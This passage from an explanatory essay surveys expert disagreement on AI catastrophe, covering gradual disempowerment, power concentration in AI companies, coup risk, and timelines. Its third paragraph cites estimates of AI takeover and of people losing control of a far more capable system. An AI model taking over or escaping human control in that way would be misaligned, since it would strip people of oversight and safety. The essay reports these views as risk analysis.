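David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, gives one of the highest estimates among those who expect disaster even with obedient AI. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%. That figure covers every cause of such a loss, so it doesn't measure the risk left after alignment. His reasons are much the same as the paper's, and he thinks liberal democracy arose because states needed educated, free citizens. He worries more about competition between institutions than about any particular dictator.

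Other experts worry more about the people in charge. One respondent in Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) considered unethical corporations a more pressing danger than evil AI, while another pointed to harms that build up slowly, such as inequality. An expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues called power centralisation a stubborn problem because the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 experts, whose main worries included democratic backsliding and AI companies gaining power over the governments meant to oversee them. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) suggests only that coups could be about as important a risk as misalignment.

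Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35% in a comment on the safety leaders' survey. He said takeover was the main reason he expected massive loss of life in that period. One survey respondent argued that competition would lead companies and countries to build superintelligence, and could not see how people would keep control of something so much more capable. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, over half the respondents put the risk of catastrophe from losing control of AI at or above the level they considered acceptable.

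Part of the disagreement seems to be about time. Among the safety leaders, those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. If AGI arrives soon, researchers will have less time to solve alignment, so it makes sense that people with short timelines worry more about misalignment. After a convincing alignment breakthrough, the same people could reasonably favour less work on misaligned AI without having become more pessimistic about human nature.
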